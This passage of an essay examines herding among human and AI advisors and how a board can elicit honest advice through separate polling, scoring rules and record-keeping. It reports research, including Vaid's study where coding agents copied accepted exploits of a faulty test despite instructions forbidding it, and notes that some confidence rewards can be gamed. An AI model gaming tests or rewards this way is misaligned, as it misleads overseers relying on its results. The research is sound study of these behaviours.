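| 0 (independent) | 55% | 0.775 |
| 0.07 | 58% | 0.760 |
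| 0.42 | 74% | 0.704 |
| 0.77 | 90% | 0.668 |
| 1 (identical) | 100% | 0.650 |

One recommendation to delegate raises the board's probability from 0.50 to 0.65. If the second system is independent, its agreement adds another 12.5 percentage points, but with a correlation of 0.42 it adds only about 5. At that correlation, the systems would agree nearly three-quarters of the time, so the board would often be reassured by agreement that provides little evidence.

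Consulting more systems doesn't help much. If n advisors make errors of the same typical size and each pair has a correlation of r, averaging their estimates is as good as averaging those of this many independent advisors:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.42, six systems are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. The board cannot raise that number above 2.4 by adding more systems.

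### Why better models may be harder to tell apart

More accurate models are the most likely to advise a board, and also the most likely to share mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' Helm data, when two models both got a question wrong, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised the chance that they gave the same wrong answer by about 5.5 percentage points. Having the same developer raised it by only about 2 points. A second opinion from a different company's model may therefore be less independent than a board expects.

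One possible reason is that the best models get only the hardest questions wrong, and these may be the ones where a particular wrong answer looks right even after careful thought.

The pattern resembles Scharfstein and Stein's assumption that able advisors see the same evidence, which is why advisors in their model can protect their reputations by failing together. But less able advisors in the model make independent mistakes, while weaker AI systems share some of their mistakes. On a second set of questions in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the open models' errors had a correlation of about 0.29. Buyers might well still judge AI systems the way employers judge managers in Scharfstein and Stein's model, so that if every leading system recommended the same failed project, none would look worse than its rivals.

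AI graders can also reward shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues studied the common practice of using one model's answers to mark another's. The grader marked wrong answers as right when it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own answers were wrong.

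A developer who used such a grader in training would unintentionally reward models for agreeing with the grader's mistakes. That would be a kind of reputational herding by selection. Kim and colleagues only graded finished models, so they didn't test whether training with a grader makes models more alike.

### Which way the advice leans

The best-known evidence of a consensus in business advice comes from Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), who tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* that the researchers ran about 15,000 simulations in which a model had to choose between two solutions to a company's problem. For example, the choice might be between long-term and short-term growth, or between using technology to automate jobs and using it to help people do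 them.

The models usually gave similar answers, favouring augmentation and the long term, although their choices should have varied if they were responding to each company's circumstances. In many cases this pattern remained when the researchers reworded the question or asked for pros and cons. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Levina compares the models to new business graduates who repeat whatever is popular.

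This consensus is moderate. A system that favours augmentation would probably tell the board to let AI suggest prices and have staff approve them. That could still be bad advice for a particular company, such as one that will run out of money before any long-term plan pays off.

Other research found that models are too optimistic about AI itself. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) gave 11 models 100 open-ended requests for advice on investments, courses of study, careers and startups. Each model had to rank five recommendations per request. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first when it did. It was in nearly every list about startups or study, but in only 41% of those about investments.

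Those lists don't prove bias, since AI may have been a good recommendation. Trabelsi and colleagues therefore compared the models' salary estimates with official American records. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for AI jobs and by 3.5% for similar jobs outside AI. In another test, changing only the job title to one related to AI raised the estimated salary by about 10%, although the AI jobs in the records paid only 2.7% more than their matches. All 11 models' estimates were more generous for AI jobs. The models also overestimated how many degrees and other qualifications AI programmes awarded, by about 28% more than for similar computing programmes.

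These results have different implications for the board, but they don't contradict each other, because a model can overrate AI as a career or a business and still recommend that people make the final decisions. Neither study examined whether a company should let AI systems decide for it.

*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) asked models directly about human experts and algorithms. It also showed them how each had performed and had them choose which to rely on. The models' biases were inconsistent, so an AI system's general statements about trusting human judgement may be a poor guide to what it will recommend in a particular case.

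AI advisors varied more on financial risk. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026), GPT was moderately aggressive and the least consistent, Gemini was moderately risky and very consistent, and Llama was more cautious. All three adjusted their answers when told to respond as an investor of a particular age, wealth or experience.

*One Size Fits None* (2026) found that models based their investment advice mainly on how much risk clients said they could tolerate, and largely ignored other circumstances, such as age, income and how soon the client would need the money. A 30-year-old with a secure job and a 64-year-old about to retire might therefore get similar advice if both called themselves bold. By the same logic, a board that describes itself as ambitious may get ambitious advice from every AI system it asks, because it gave them all the same description.

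Models also differ in simulated military crises. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend what a state should do in 151 scenarios. In questions about how far to escalate a crisis, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Of the 28 pairs of models, 27 gave significantly different answers. But all eight models almost always recommended against a state pursuing nuclear weapons of its own.

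A model that was cautious on one question wasn't always cautious on another. Claude was among the least forceful models in crises, but it rejected arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. A board that wants to know whether an AI system tends to favor delegation should therefore test it on delegation questions rather than infer this from how it handles investments.

Jensen and colleagues also put the same crisis to the same model five times, and all five answers matched in only 43% of cases. If the board asks each of its two AI systems once, whether they agree may depend partly on chance.

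In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. They could make eight kinds of concession, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model ever made any, even when losing. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. In Jensen and colleagues' scenarios, by contrast, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers.

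Part of this gap comes from how the two studies count. A game counts if a model uses the weapons even once, so a model with a 5% chance of using them on each turn would do so in 64% of 20-turn games. Payne's models were also playing to win rather than advising someone else. Deadlines made a difference too, with GPT-5.2 using tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. A board might therefore get bolder advice from an AI system if it mentions a deadline.

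*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) found milder behaviour in geopolitical simulations. Models rarely justified their choices in openly adversarial terms, and ChatGPT and Qwen tended to cooperate. The models didn't settle on a common strategy.

The evidence therefore conflicts on whether AI advice is aggressive, and it doesn't support the idea that models share a general bias toward risk. Their advice is most alike on fashionable business strategy and the promise of AI. For the board, the most relevant shared error is probably optimism about AI, which could lead every system to overestimate what delegation would save, even if each also recommends keeping people in charge.

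### Agreement without copying

Models can share mistakes without seeing one another's answers. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models 529 questions about quantities that are hard to look up, like the number of piano tuners in a city. The models answered each question many times before any discussion. They tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Even after Fortuna and Bertalanič allowed for this tendency, different models' average errors on each question correlated at 0.60 to 0.69.

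Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced the typical error by only 1.7%, whereas averaging 30 answers with independent, unbiased errors would have reduced it by at least 74%. Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy had an error 6.6% lower than teams made up of just one of those models, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

Fortuna and Bertalanič then let groups of copies of the same model read one another's answers and revise their own. Three rounds of this debate reduced the differences between answers by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged. A board that let its AI advisors confer could end up with a nearly unanimous recommendation that was no more accurate than their first answers.

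The shared errors might come from training on similar text, from features of the questions or from mistakes in the answer key. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked the answer key and found it wasn't the main source, but they couldn't separate the other two explanations. Spiro lists overlapping training text, similar designs and similar training for helpfulness as possible causes. Training for helpfulness would involve evaluators, so even when advisors agree without copying each other, their agreement may partly reflect what people reward.

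Spiro also found weak evidence that models inherited biases from people. Across five subjects, the models' biases had a correlation of 0.87 with the biases human forecasters showed before ChatGPT was released. But five subjects is a small sample, and the resemblance disappeared in a smaller set of later questions.

If the advisors agree because their training was similar, their agreement is closer to what Bikhchandani and Sharma called spurious herding than to copying. Hiding the advisors' recommendations from one another wouldn't fix this. The board would need evidence from outside the models' training data, such as the results of a trial in its own shops.

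### What models do when they can see others' choices

Some models rely on their own evidence more than people do. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an earlier experiment on 32 financial professionals in London, replacing the professionals with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro. Traders took turns choosing whether to buy, sell or not trade an asset worth either 0 or 100. They could see the earlier trades, and each had a private signal that was right 70% of the time.

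In one version, the price fully reflected earlier trades, so the best plan was always to buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one. The models did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In another, the price adjusted slowly, and copying earlier traders was sometimes more profitable. The models still followed their signals in 97% of decisions, and the professionals in 51%.

The models avoided herding partly by mistake, because they often ignored what could be inferred from earlier trades. In one case, the price had fallen to 15.52 after four sales, but a model with a bad signal valued the asset at 30 based on that signal alone, so it bought. This habit loses an investor money, but it is useful in an advisor because a board can combine several advisors' reports without counting anything twice if each reports only its own evidence.

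Instructions could change this behaviour. Hansen and Lee told the models whenever copying was the best choice. In the version with slow prices, the models then copied earlier traders in 47% of decisions, and their average expected earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency.

The models behaved much the same whether the experiment's currency was worthless or worth a million pounds a unit, and whether Hansen and Lee told them to act like a professional trader or an ordinary person. This suggests that describing a reward to a model may not affect it as a real reward affects a person with a career. But nobody in the experiment judged the traders' ability, so it tested whether models copy, not whether a concern for reputation would make them do so.

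The experiment also showed that associations from training can override evidence. When red stood for good news and green for bad news, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the wrong trade every time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't affected. Romasanta and her co-authors similarly suggest that models give fashionable strategy advice because they have learned to associate words such as "augmentation" with progress.

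Models seem to follow others more when they see an existing forecast. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), models forecast companies' earnings from official filings, with or without the consensus of professional analysts. Seeing the consensus raised the share of forecasts within the analysts' range from 41% to 60%, but made the forecasts less accurate. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models stayed close to the market's forecast when their instructions included market data, although they tended to be less confident than the market about near-certain events.

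Staying close to a market can be sensible because markets are often well informed. The earnings result is more worrying because accuracy fell, which means the models gave the consensus too much weight. Hansen and Lee's traders may have resisted because they saw only a list of trades and would have had to work out what those trades implied.

The strongest evidence that AI agents copy one another comes from a study of cheating rather than advice. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test. Correct code failed this test, so agents could pass only by exploiting the fault, which the instructions forbade. Agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. When the record showed an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it showed only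 honest work.

An accepted cheat shows an agent both a method that works and a sign that the evaluator approves. To separate the two, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, and 34% of the agents who saw those cheats still cheated. Approval therefore mattered, but many agents copied without it, much as in an informational cascade.

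The evaluator's standard could also encourage cheating when there was nobody to copy. Agents working alone with an empty record cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working in teams, also with an empty record but without that sentence in their instructions, cheated in 4 of 68. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that what an evaluator rewards can change an AI agent's behaviour. It does not show reputational herding, because the agents needed to get one piece of work accepted and had no reputation at stake.

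The effect depended heavily on the model. Among GPT-4.1 agents, 9% cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat and 86% when it contained one. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the shares were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking may depend on the setting, because another study found that an earlier Claude model copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

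Vaid found that an honest teammate's warning worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was marked as accepted. A board that consults several AI systems should therefore ask for objections before it reveals which recommendation it likes. Cheating also carried over to new problems within the same conversation, but this largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Starting a new session for each question is a simple precaution.

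### A test with the consensus hidden and shown

The board can test its own AI systems for herding with the earlier method of asking the same question many times and changing one detail. It would first show or hide the other advisors' recommendations, then change who will judge the answer. It should use the same documents throughout, such as the results of a pricing trial that lean slightly against delegating, and vary the order of the options, as Jensen and colleagues recommend.

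In the "shown" version, the board adds that the other advisors all recommend delegating but haven't seen the trial results. Their advice is therefore little reason to change an honest answer. The board then describes one of two judges. One is an auditor, who will score the advice against what happens and will find out how both options would have worked. The other is a committee, which will rate the advice this week by comparing it with the other advisors' recommendations.

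Suppose one system recommends delegating this often in 100 runs of each version:

| Who will judge the advice | Consensus hidden | Consensus shown | Effect of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An auditor, by the results | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| A committee, by comparison with other advisors | 35% | 80% | 45 points |

Showing advisors the consensus has a much larger effect when the committee judges them than when the auditor does. The extra 35 points are consistent with reputational herding, and with 100 runs of each version, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 20 points. The 10-point effect under the auditor more likely comes from advisors treating the others' advice as evidence, or being drawn towards any answer in the instructions.

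Other patterns would point to other causes:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Every system recommends delegating with the consensus hidden, and nothing changes when the board shows it or changes the judge | Similar training or a shared reading of the documents, not copying |
| Showing the consensus has the same effect whoever judges | Treating others' advice as evidence, or being drawn towards any stated answer |
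| Showing the consensus has a larger effect when the judge compares advisors | Reputational herding |
| The system moves away from the consensus when only an advisor who is right alone will be rewarded | Anti-herding |
| Changing the judge changes the advice even with the consensus hidden | Guessing what that judge wants to hear |

A system might take the mention of a committee as an instruction to agree. The board can check this by adding a version in which the committee says it values independent advice. If the system then stops following the others, it is responding to what the committee seems to want. The board could use that to get better advice, but the system's earlier agreement with the others was not good evidence.

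The board could run the same test on old decisions whose results it knows. If showing the consensus makes the advice less accurate, as it did for earnings forecasts, the system is giving other opinions too much weight, whatever the reason. The company's own decisions are best for this, because the system is unlikely to have seen their results in training.

Even if its instructions don't mention the other advisors, an AI advisor keeps what it has already learned about its industry's opinions. To look for a bias towards AI, the board can use Trabelsi and colleagues' method of changing only a label. It could describe the pricing system once as an AI system and once as an outside pricing firm, with the same costs, error rates and trial results. If the AI advisor recommends delegating to the AI system in 70% of runs but to the firm in 50%, the label alone accounts for the 20-point difference.

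## How to make honest caution pay

Once a board knows which way reputation pushes its advisors, it can change how it collects, scores and rewards their advice. It should probably start by collecting each recommendation before the advisor hears anyone else's, because that change takes the least effort. Scoring, record-keeping and contracts take more effort, and each can make advice worse if the board has misjudged the problem.

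### Collect the first opinions separately

Advisors who hear one another can become more accurate individually while the group becomes less accurate. Suppose ten advisors estimate the savings from an AI pricing system. Each private estimate is typically off by $10 million, independently of the others, so their average is off by about $3.2 million. If the first advisor announces an estimate and the other nine each move halfway towards it, those nine are typically off by only about $7.1 million each. But the average of all ten is now off by about $5.7 million, because every estimate includes at least half of the first advisor's error.

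*Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) found this pattern on Estimize, a website where analysts, students and others forecast company earnings. Users who looked at other people's forecasts first were more accurate, but the consensus they produced was less accurate. Because people with little information of their own might look more often, Da and Huang also ran an experiment with the site in 2015. They hid the existing forecasts from randomly chosen users, who forecast blind and could then revise. In a pilot with 13 stocks, the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten stocks and less accurate for two. Estimize hid the consensus from all forecasters that November, and its consensus became more accurate over the following year.

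Most Estimize users weren't professional analysts, so the experiment is better evidence about copying than about fear for one's career. Collecting forecasts separately does less to remove that fear than to prevent copying.

Asking advisors separately can even lose evidence when the board starts with a strong opinion. Suppose the board thinks delegation has a 70% chance of being better, the consultant's signals are right 75% of the time and the head of technology's are right 65% of the time. If they answer separately, the head recommends delegation whatever the head's own evidence shows. If the consultant speaks first and recommends holding back, the probability that delegation is better falls to 44% and the head can report honestly. If the head's evidence favors delegation, it raises the probability to 59% and reverses the decision. If the consultant recommends delegation instead, the head's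 evidence couldn't change the decision.

In *Information aggregation in debate*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001) therefore suggest that a few people might speak openly first, and the rest answer separately once opinion is nearly even.

### Who should speak first

Many institutions that debate in the open ask junior members to speak first so they won't defer to their seniors. The Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, did this in capital cases. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the rule can fail.

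In one of their examples, four advisors have signals that are right 62.5%, 64.3%, 73.5% and 83.3% of the time, and the two options start out equally likely to be better. Suppose the first three have evidence for delegating and the most able has evidence against it. If they speak in order from least to most able, the first two raise the probability that delegating is better to 75%. The third would recommend delegating with either signal, so the board learns nothing from that advice. The most able advisor then lowers the probability to 37.5%, and the board does not delegate. If the most able had spoken third, the last advisor could have reported honestly and raised the probability to 62.5%, the correct figure given all four signals.

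No speaking order works for every group. With five or more advisors of similar ability, there may be no order that brings out all the evidence needed for the decision. *Optimizing Voting Order on Sequential Juries* (2020) proves that when three honest jurors of different abilities vote in turn, the majority verdict is more reliable if they vote from most to least able than from least to most able. If the board has no strong opinion of its own, it can avoid the problem of order by asking for written answers.

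The board may also let advisors revise their answers when new evidence arrives. In *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision*, Lukyanov (2025) studies whether an advisor should learn what a colleague said before revising. Hearing that the colleague agreed can encourage an advisor to stand by a first answer that the new evidence contradicts. Under certain conditions, the best policy is to reveal some agreements and no disagreements. An advisor who hears nothing then has reason to suspect that the colleague disagreed, which makes it easier to change the answer. In Lukyanov's example, this policy produces only about three more correct decisions per thousand than revealing everything, and secrecy can be better when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Most boards could simply lock the first answers and give no feedback before the revision.

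### When a second opinion spoils the first

A later check can make the original advisor more reckless. *When Second Opinions Hurt* (Liu and Sanyal, 2011) models a government that starts a reform on an expert's advice and may cancel it after bad interim news. If the government cancels the reform, it never finds out whether the expert was wrong.

Suppose half of advisors are always right about delegation, the other half are right 65% of the time, and all advisors know which half they are in. Delegating and holding back are equally likely to be the better choice, and the board learns nothing if it holds back. Less able advisors whose evidence favours delegation then recommend it only 73% of the time, because holding back hides their ignorance. Now suppose the board adds a review partway through the project, after which it cancels every bad project and one good project in five. These advisors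 then recommend delegation 91% of the time on the same evidence, because a cancelled project no longer proves them wrong.

Suppose a good project returns 100, a bad one loses 120, and starting either costs 60 that the company can't recover. Without the review, the company expects to make 3.24 each time it asks for advice. The review would raise this to 3.54 if the advice stayed the same, but the advice changes, and expected profit falls to 3.18. A review that condemned only one good project in ten would more than double the original profit, so the risk comes from mediocre reviews.

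The board can reduce the danger by still trying to find out whether the system works after cancelling it, for example by keeping it running in one shop. In Liu and Sanyal's benchmark, where the truth always becomes known, even the less able advisors report their evidence honestly.

### Score stated probabilities

Advisors who care about reputation tend to reveal which option they favour but not how strongly. A board can pay for the missing information with a scoring rule, which sets a payment from the probability an advisor states and what then happens. The rule is proper if advisors expect the highest payment when they state what they really believe. The best-known example uses squared error:

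score = 1 − (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the consultant thinks there is a 65% chance that a pricing trial will meet its target. Saying 65% gives an expected score of 0.7725, compared with 0.71 for saying 90% and 0.75 for saying 50%. Misstating a belief by d lowers the score by d² on average.

The payment works better the more it is worth relative to reputation. In the earlier example, a consultant who believed 62% did better for their reputation by saying 56%. If the difference between the worst and best scores is worth as much to the consultant as the difference between no reputation and a perfect one, the consultant says 58%. If it is worth ten times as much, the consultant says 61%. The last bit of shading is hard to remove because misstating a belief by one percentage point lowers the score by only 0.0001 on average,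 while the gain in reputation is roughly proportional to the shading.

Proper scores also stop encouraging honesty when only the top scorer is rewarded. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first expects a 20% chance of winning, because that forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen. If the first says 95% instead, that forecaster wins if the event happens, and so expects an 80% chance of winning. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games.

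Witkowski and colleagues prove that if a contest never uses chance to pick the winner, it cannot make honesty strictly best for everyone. They propose a lottery in which better scores earn better odds. With two forecasters, the first one's chance of winning is (1 + first score − second score) / 2. In the example, the first forecaster has a 50.5% chance of winning by being honest and a 49.4% chance by saying 95%. The lottery restores the incentive to be honest, but on a single question it barely favours the better forecaster. A board that doesn't need a contest would do better to pay each advisor for their own score.

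Scoring also requires questions whose answers the board will eventually learn. The board can't score answers to "Should we delegate?", but it can score answers to "Will the trial's error rate stay below 2% for three months?" if the trial will go ahead whatever the advisors say.

### Keep a record of cautious advice

Advice to hold back often earns no credit because nobody later checks it. The board can correct this by logging the options it rejects, who advised against them and how confident they were. It should also record in advance what would show that the caution was right or wrong, and when it will check.

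For example, the head of technology might advise against delegating loan approvals, with 65% confidence, because defaults would rise. The board could delegate approvals at only ten branches, chosen at random. Under the test set in the entry, the caution would be right if, after two years, defaults at those branches were at least one percentage point higher than at similar branches. Without the trial, the board could compare the company's default rate with that of a competitor that delegated, though differences between the companies' customers would make the result less certain.

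The record changes advisors' incentives even if it doesn't always show which option was better. In the earlier case of slow, hidden harms, advisors had to be 81% sure that holding back was better before they recommended it. If the review had a 50% chance of revealing the better option before the board next chose its advisors, they would have to be only 61% sure.

A record also helps the board keep learning about its advisors. In Lukyanov and Vlasova's model of projects that depend on the client's effort, stronger career concerns can make even able experts settle permanently on safe advice. The client then learns nothing more about their ability.

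The remedy backfires if the board opens the log only after disasters, because that favours advisors who always predict them. Advisors may also stick to a recorded opinion because they fear that changing it will make them look incompetent. They should therefore be able to add dated revisions to the log, and the board should score each revision on the evidence available at the time. Someone other than the advisor should measure the result.

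### Protect reasonable advice that fails

Advisors may recommend a risky option too rarely because people see its failures but not the opportunities missed by avoiding it. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) shows that paying advisors after a failure is a cheaper remedy than the obvious one, a bonus for success.

In the model, an advisor privately judges how likely a project is to succeed, and the company carries out whatever the advisor recommends. Neither knows how able the advisor is. The company wants to influence only advisors who are just confident enough that the project is worthwhile, because more confident advisors would recommend it anyway. A success bonus goes mostly to those more confident advisors. Projects fail more often when recommended by the advisors the company is trying to persuade.

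Suppose the company wants advisors to recommend delegation once they are 60% confident, but at that level they expect to be 0.05 worse off than if they recommended holding back. Among those who recommend delegation, confidence is spread evenly from 60% to 90%, so on average 75% of the projects succeed.

| When the company pays | Payment needed | How often it pays | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
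| After a failure | 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125 | 25% | 0.031 |
| After a success | 0.05 / 0.60 = 0.083 | 75% | 0.063 |

Both payments give the advisor at 60% the missing 0.05, but the success bonus costs twice as much. If the board could justify paying no more than 0.05 after a failure, it would also have to pay 0.05 after a success, for an average cost of 0.050. A board could also protect the advisor without cash, by guaranteeing the next contract or by judging whether the advice was reasonable when the advisor gave it.

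Lukyanov and colleagues also prove that the company should never remove all the excess caution. Suppose a success earns the company 2 and a failure loses 3, so a project with a 60% chance of success breaks even. Raising the bar from 60% to 61% excludes one recommendation in 30. Those projects are worth only 0.025 each on average, so the company loses about 0.0008 per recommendation. But advisors need less encouragement to recommend a project with a 61% chance, so the company can pay them less after every failure. If the payment fell from 0.125 to 0.115, the company would save about 0.004 per recommendation. In the paper's own numerical example, the ideal bar is 50%, career concerns raise it to 52.5%, and the best contract lowers it only to 50.8%.

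These results are theoretical, and they depend on advisors still preferring success to safe advice. If failure paid too well by comparison, advisors might recommend the projects they trusted least. The cost advantage can also disappear if the company can cut the advisor's basic fee to offset the payments. Advisors who know their own ability may already take too many risks in order to look confident, as in Chen's model, and protecting them when they fail would make this worse.

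Failure pay would also be wrong where advisors already recommend delegation too readily. When harms are slow and hidden, an advisor needs 81% confidence to recommend caution. Removing the small penalty for wrongly recommending delegation would raise that threshold to 94%, while removing the penalty for wrongly recommending caution would lower it to 59%. The board should therefore protect advisors from being penalized for the recommendation they are too afraid to make.

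### Decide what the evaluator sees

The board may ask an internal reviewer to stop bad projects before they begin. If outsiders learn of a veto, the advisor's reputation suffers as much as it would from a failed launch, because both show that the advisor recommended a bad project. If the veto is confidential, outsiders can't tell a vetoed project from one that nobody proposed. Lukyanov and colleagues find that this confidentiality protects advisors and reduces the payment they need.

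Confidentiality has this advantage only while advisors are too cautious. In the paper's example, no payment is needed at the chosen bar once a confidential review catches 5% of bad projects or a public review catches 7%. If reviews catch more than that, the company might have to discourage risky advice, and confidentiality could make that more expensive.

Experiments with committees give mixed support for secrecy. *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them* (Renes and Visser, 2024) cites an experiment by Fehrler and Hughes in which transparency made members less willing to share information and change their minds. In Renes and Visser's own experiment, pairs of participants decided whether to go ahead with a project while others judged their ability. Some evaluators saw only the decision, and others also saw how confident the members said they were. Evaluators who saw these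 statements learned considerably more about ability, even though in theory members who care about their reputations will all claim the same confidence, making the statements useless. A board might therefore keep early discussion private but ask each advisor for a signed final opinion with reasons.

*Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) models a panel whose members submit signed reports without seeing one another's. Each member has a known conflict of interest, such as a financial tie, that favours one answer. If the organiser names each person's conflict, outsiders partly excuse bad advice as predictable bias, so members gain little by resisting that bias. Publishing only how many members' conflicts favour each answer, after the reports are final, removes that excuse but still helps outsiders interpret the panel's advice.

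In a large panel where almost everyone follows their own interest, the incentive to report contrary evidence is four times as strong when nothing is published about conflicts as when they are named, and five times as strong when only the count is published. Publishing only the count can't work if outsiders already know who has which conflict, as they probably would with the board's four advisors.

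Some dishonesty can help a board learn which advisors are biased. Pavesi and Scotti (2019), in *Good Lies*, point out that if biased and unbiased advisors both tell the truth, their advice doesn't reveal who is biased. Suppose half of advisors secretly favour delegation, each advisor's evidence is right 65% of the time, and delegation is better half the time. If biased advisors recommend delegation in half the cases where their evidence opposes it, they are right only 57.5% of the time. If the board keeps only advisors who were right, 53% of them will be unbiased, up from 50%, but the advice it gets today will be right 61% of the time instead of 65%.

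That trade can be worthwhile if later decisions matter much more. But Pavesi and Scotti find that it helps only when biased advisors lie more than unbiased ones. An unbiased advisor who opposes delegation merely to look independent makes the board's choice of future advisors worse.

### What carries over to AI advisors

Collecting answers separately is easier with AI systems than with people, because the board can ask each system in a new session. The evidence for doing so is also fairly strong. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found that one round of debate between AI agents removed almost all their disagreement, and that by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. Replacing one vote with one meant to verify the answer helped correct errors before the debate but not after it. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that debate improved only slightly on a majority vote of the agents'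 first answers.

Requiring agreement can reduce accuracy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), panels of AI judges that had to reach consensus fell from 49% to 44% accuracy, while panels that could discuss without having to agree stayed at about 50%. This result may not apply to a board, which would probably use stronger models.

If AI systems must speak in turn, the strongest should probably go first. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) combined one stronger model with two copies of a weaker one. When the models disagreed at the start, the stronger model's answer prevailed substantially more often if that model spoke first, and the group's final answers were also more accurate. When the stronger model spoke last, telling it to be less agreeable restored some of its influence.

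The board can also check whether a system changes its answers merely because another assistant disagrees. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) tests this by telling a model, after it answers, that another assistant or a specialist assistant disagrees, without giving reasons. A third version only asks the model to reconsider. If the model changes its answer more often in the first two versions than in the third, the difference can't come from new evidence about the question.

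Probability scoring carries over well to AI because developers can build it into training, much like the penalties for wrong answers in AI benchmarks. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models to state their confidence with each answer. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. A model that is 60% sure and states that confidence has an expected reward of 0.36.

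*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a logarithmic penalty, though also proper, has no upper limit and can reward deliberate mistakes. The same honest answer would then score −0.07 on average, so the model would do better to give an answer it knew was wrong, state zero confidence in it and score 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models could exploit some other confidence rewards in practice. Developers therefore need to check that answers stay accurate as stated confidence improves.

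Records work for AI systems too, as long as they identify the model version. Failure pay and confidential vetoes are mostly useful for human advisors, because a model has no fee or next job to protect. A board could promise the developer that one reasonable failure won't end the contract, but one customer's promise is unlikely to change how the developer trains its models. The nearest equivalent is for the developer's graders to judge advice by the evidence available at the time, so that bad luck isn't penalised.

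Models' errors are correlated, so several models add less than the same number of independent ones would, but a weaker model can be worth including if it is less similar to the others. With the correlations given earlier for leading and open models, three leading models are about as good as 1.6 independent ones. Replacing one of them with an open model raises this to about 2.2 if the open model's errors are typically the same size as the leading models', and still helps unless they are more than about 50% larger. If the models' first answers disagree, the board also learns where a trial would be most useful.

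### A checklist for the board

| What the board has found | What to change | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Advisors change their answers after hearing others | Collect and lock first opinions separately | Doing this when the board already strongly favours one option; let the best-informed advisor speak first |
| Advisors hide their doubts | Pay for squared-error scores on questions with a known end date | A single prize for the best score |
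| Correct caution earns no credit | Log rejected options, set the test in advance and review on a fixed date | Reviewing only after disasters |
| Advisors avoid delegation because its failures are visible | Protect reasonable recommendations that fail | Doing this where advisors already take too many risks |
| Advisors favour delegation because its harms are slow | Keep records for longer and protect caution that turns out wrong | Paying for failed delegation |
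| Advisors contradict others to get noticed | Pay each advisor for their own accuracy | Bonuses for being the only one who is right |
| A later review makes advisors reckless | Keep gathering evidence after cancelling | Mediocre reviews that hide who was right |
| Advisors guess when nobody can know | Ask an independent reviewer whether the question was answerable | Treating every "I don't know" as incompetence |
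| AI systems share the same mistakes | Run a trial or add a less similar model | Adding more leading models or making them agree |
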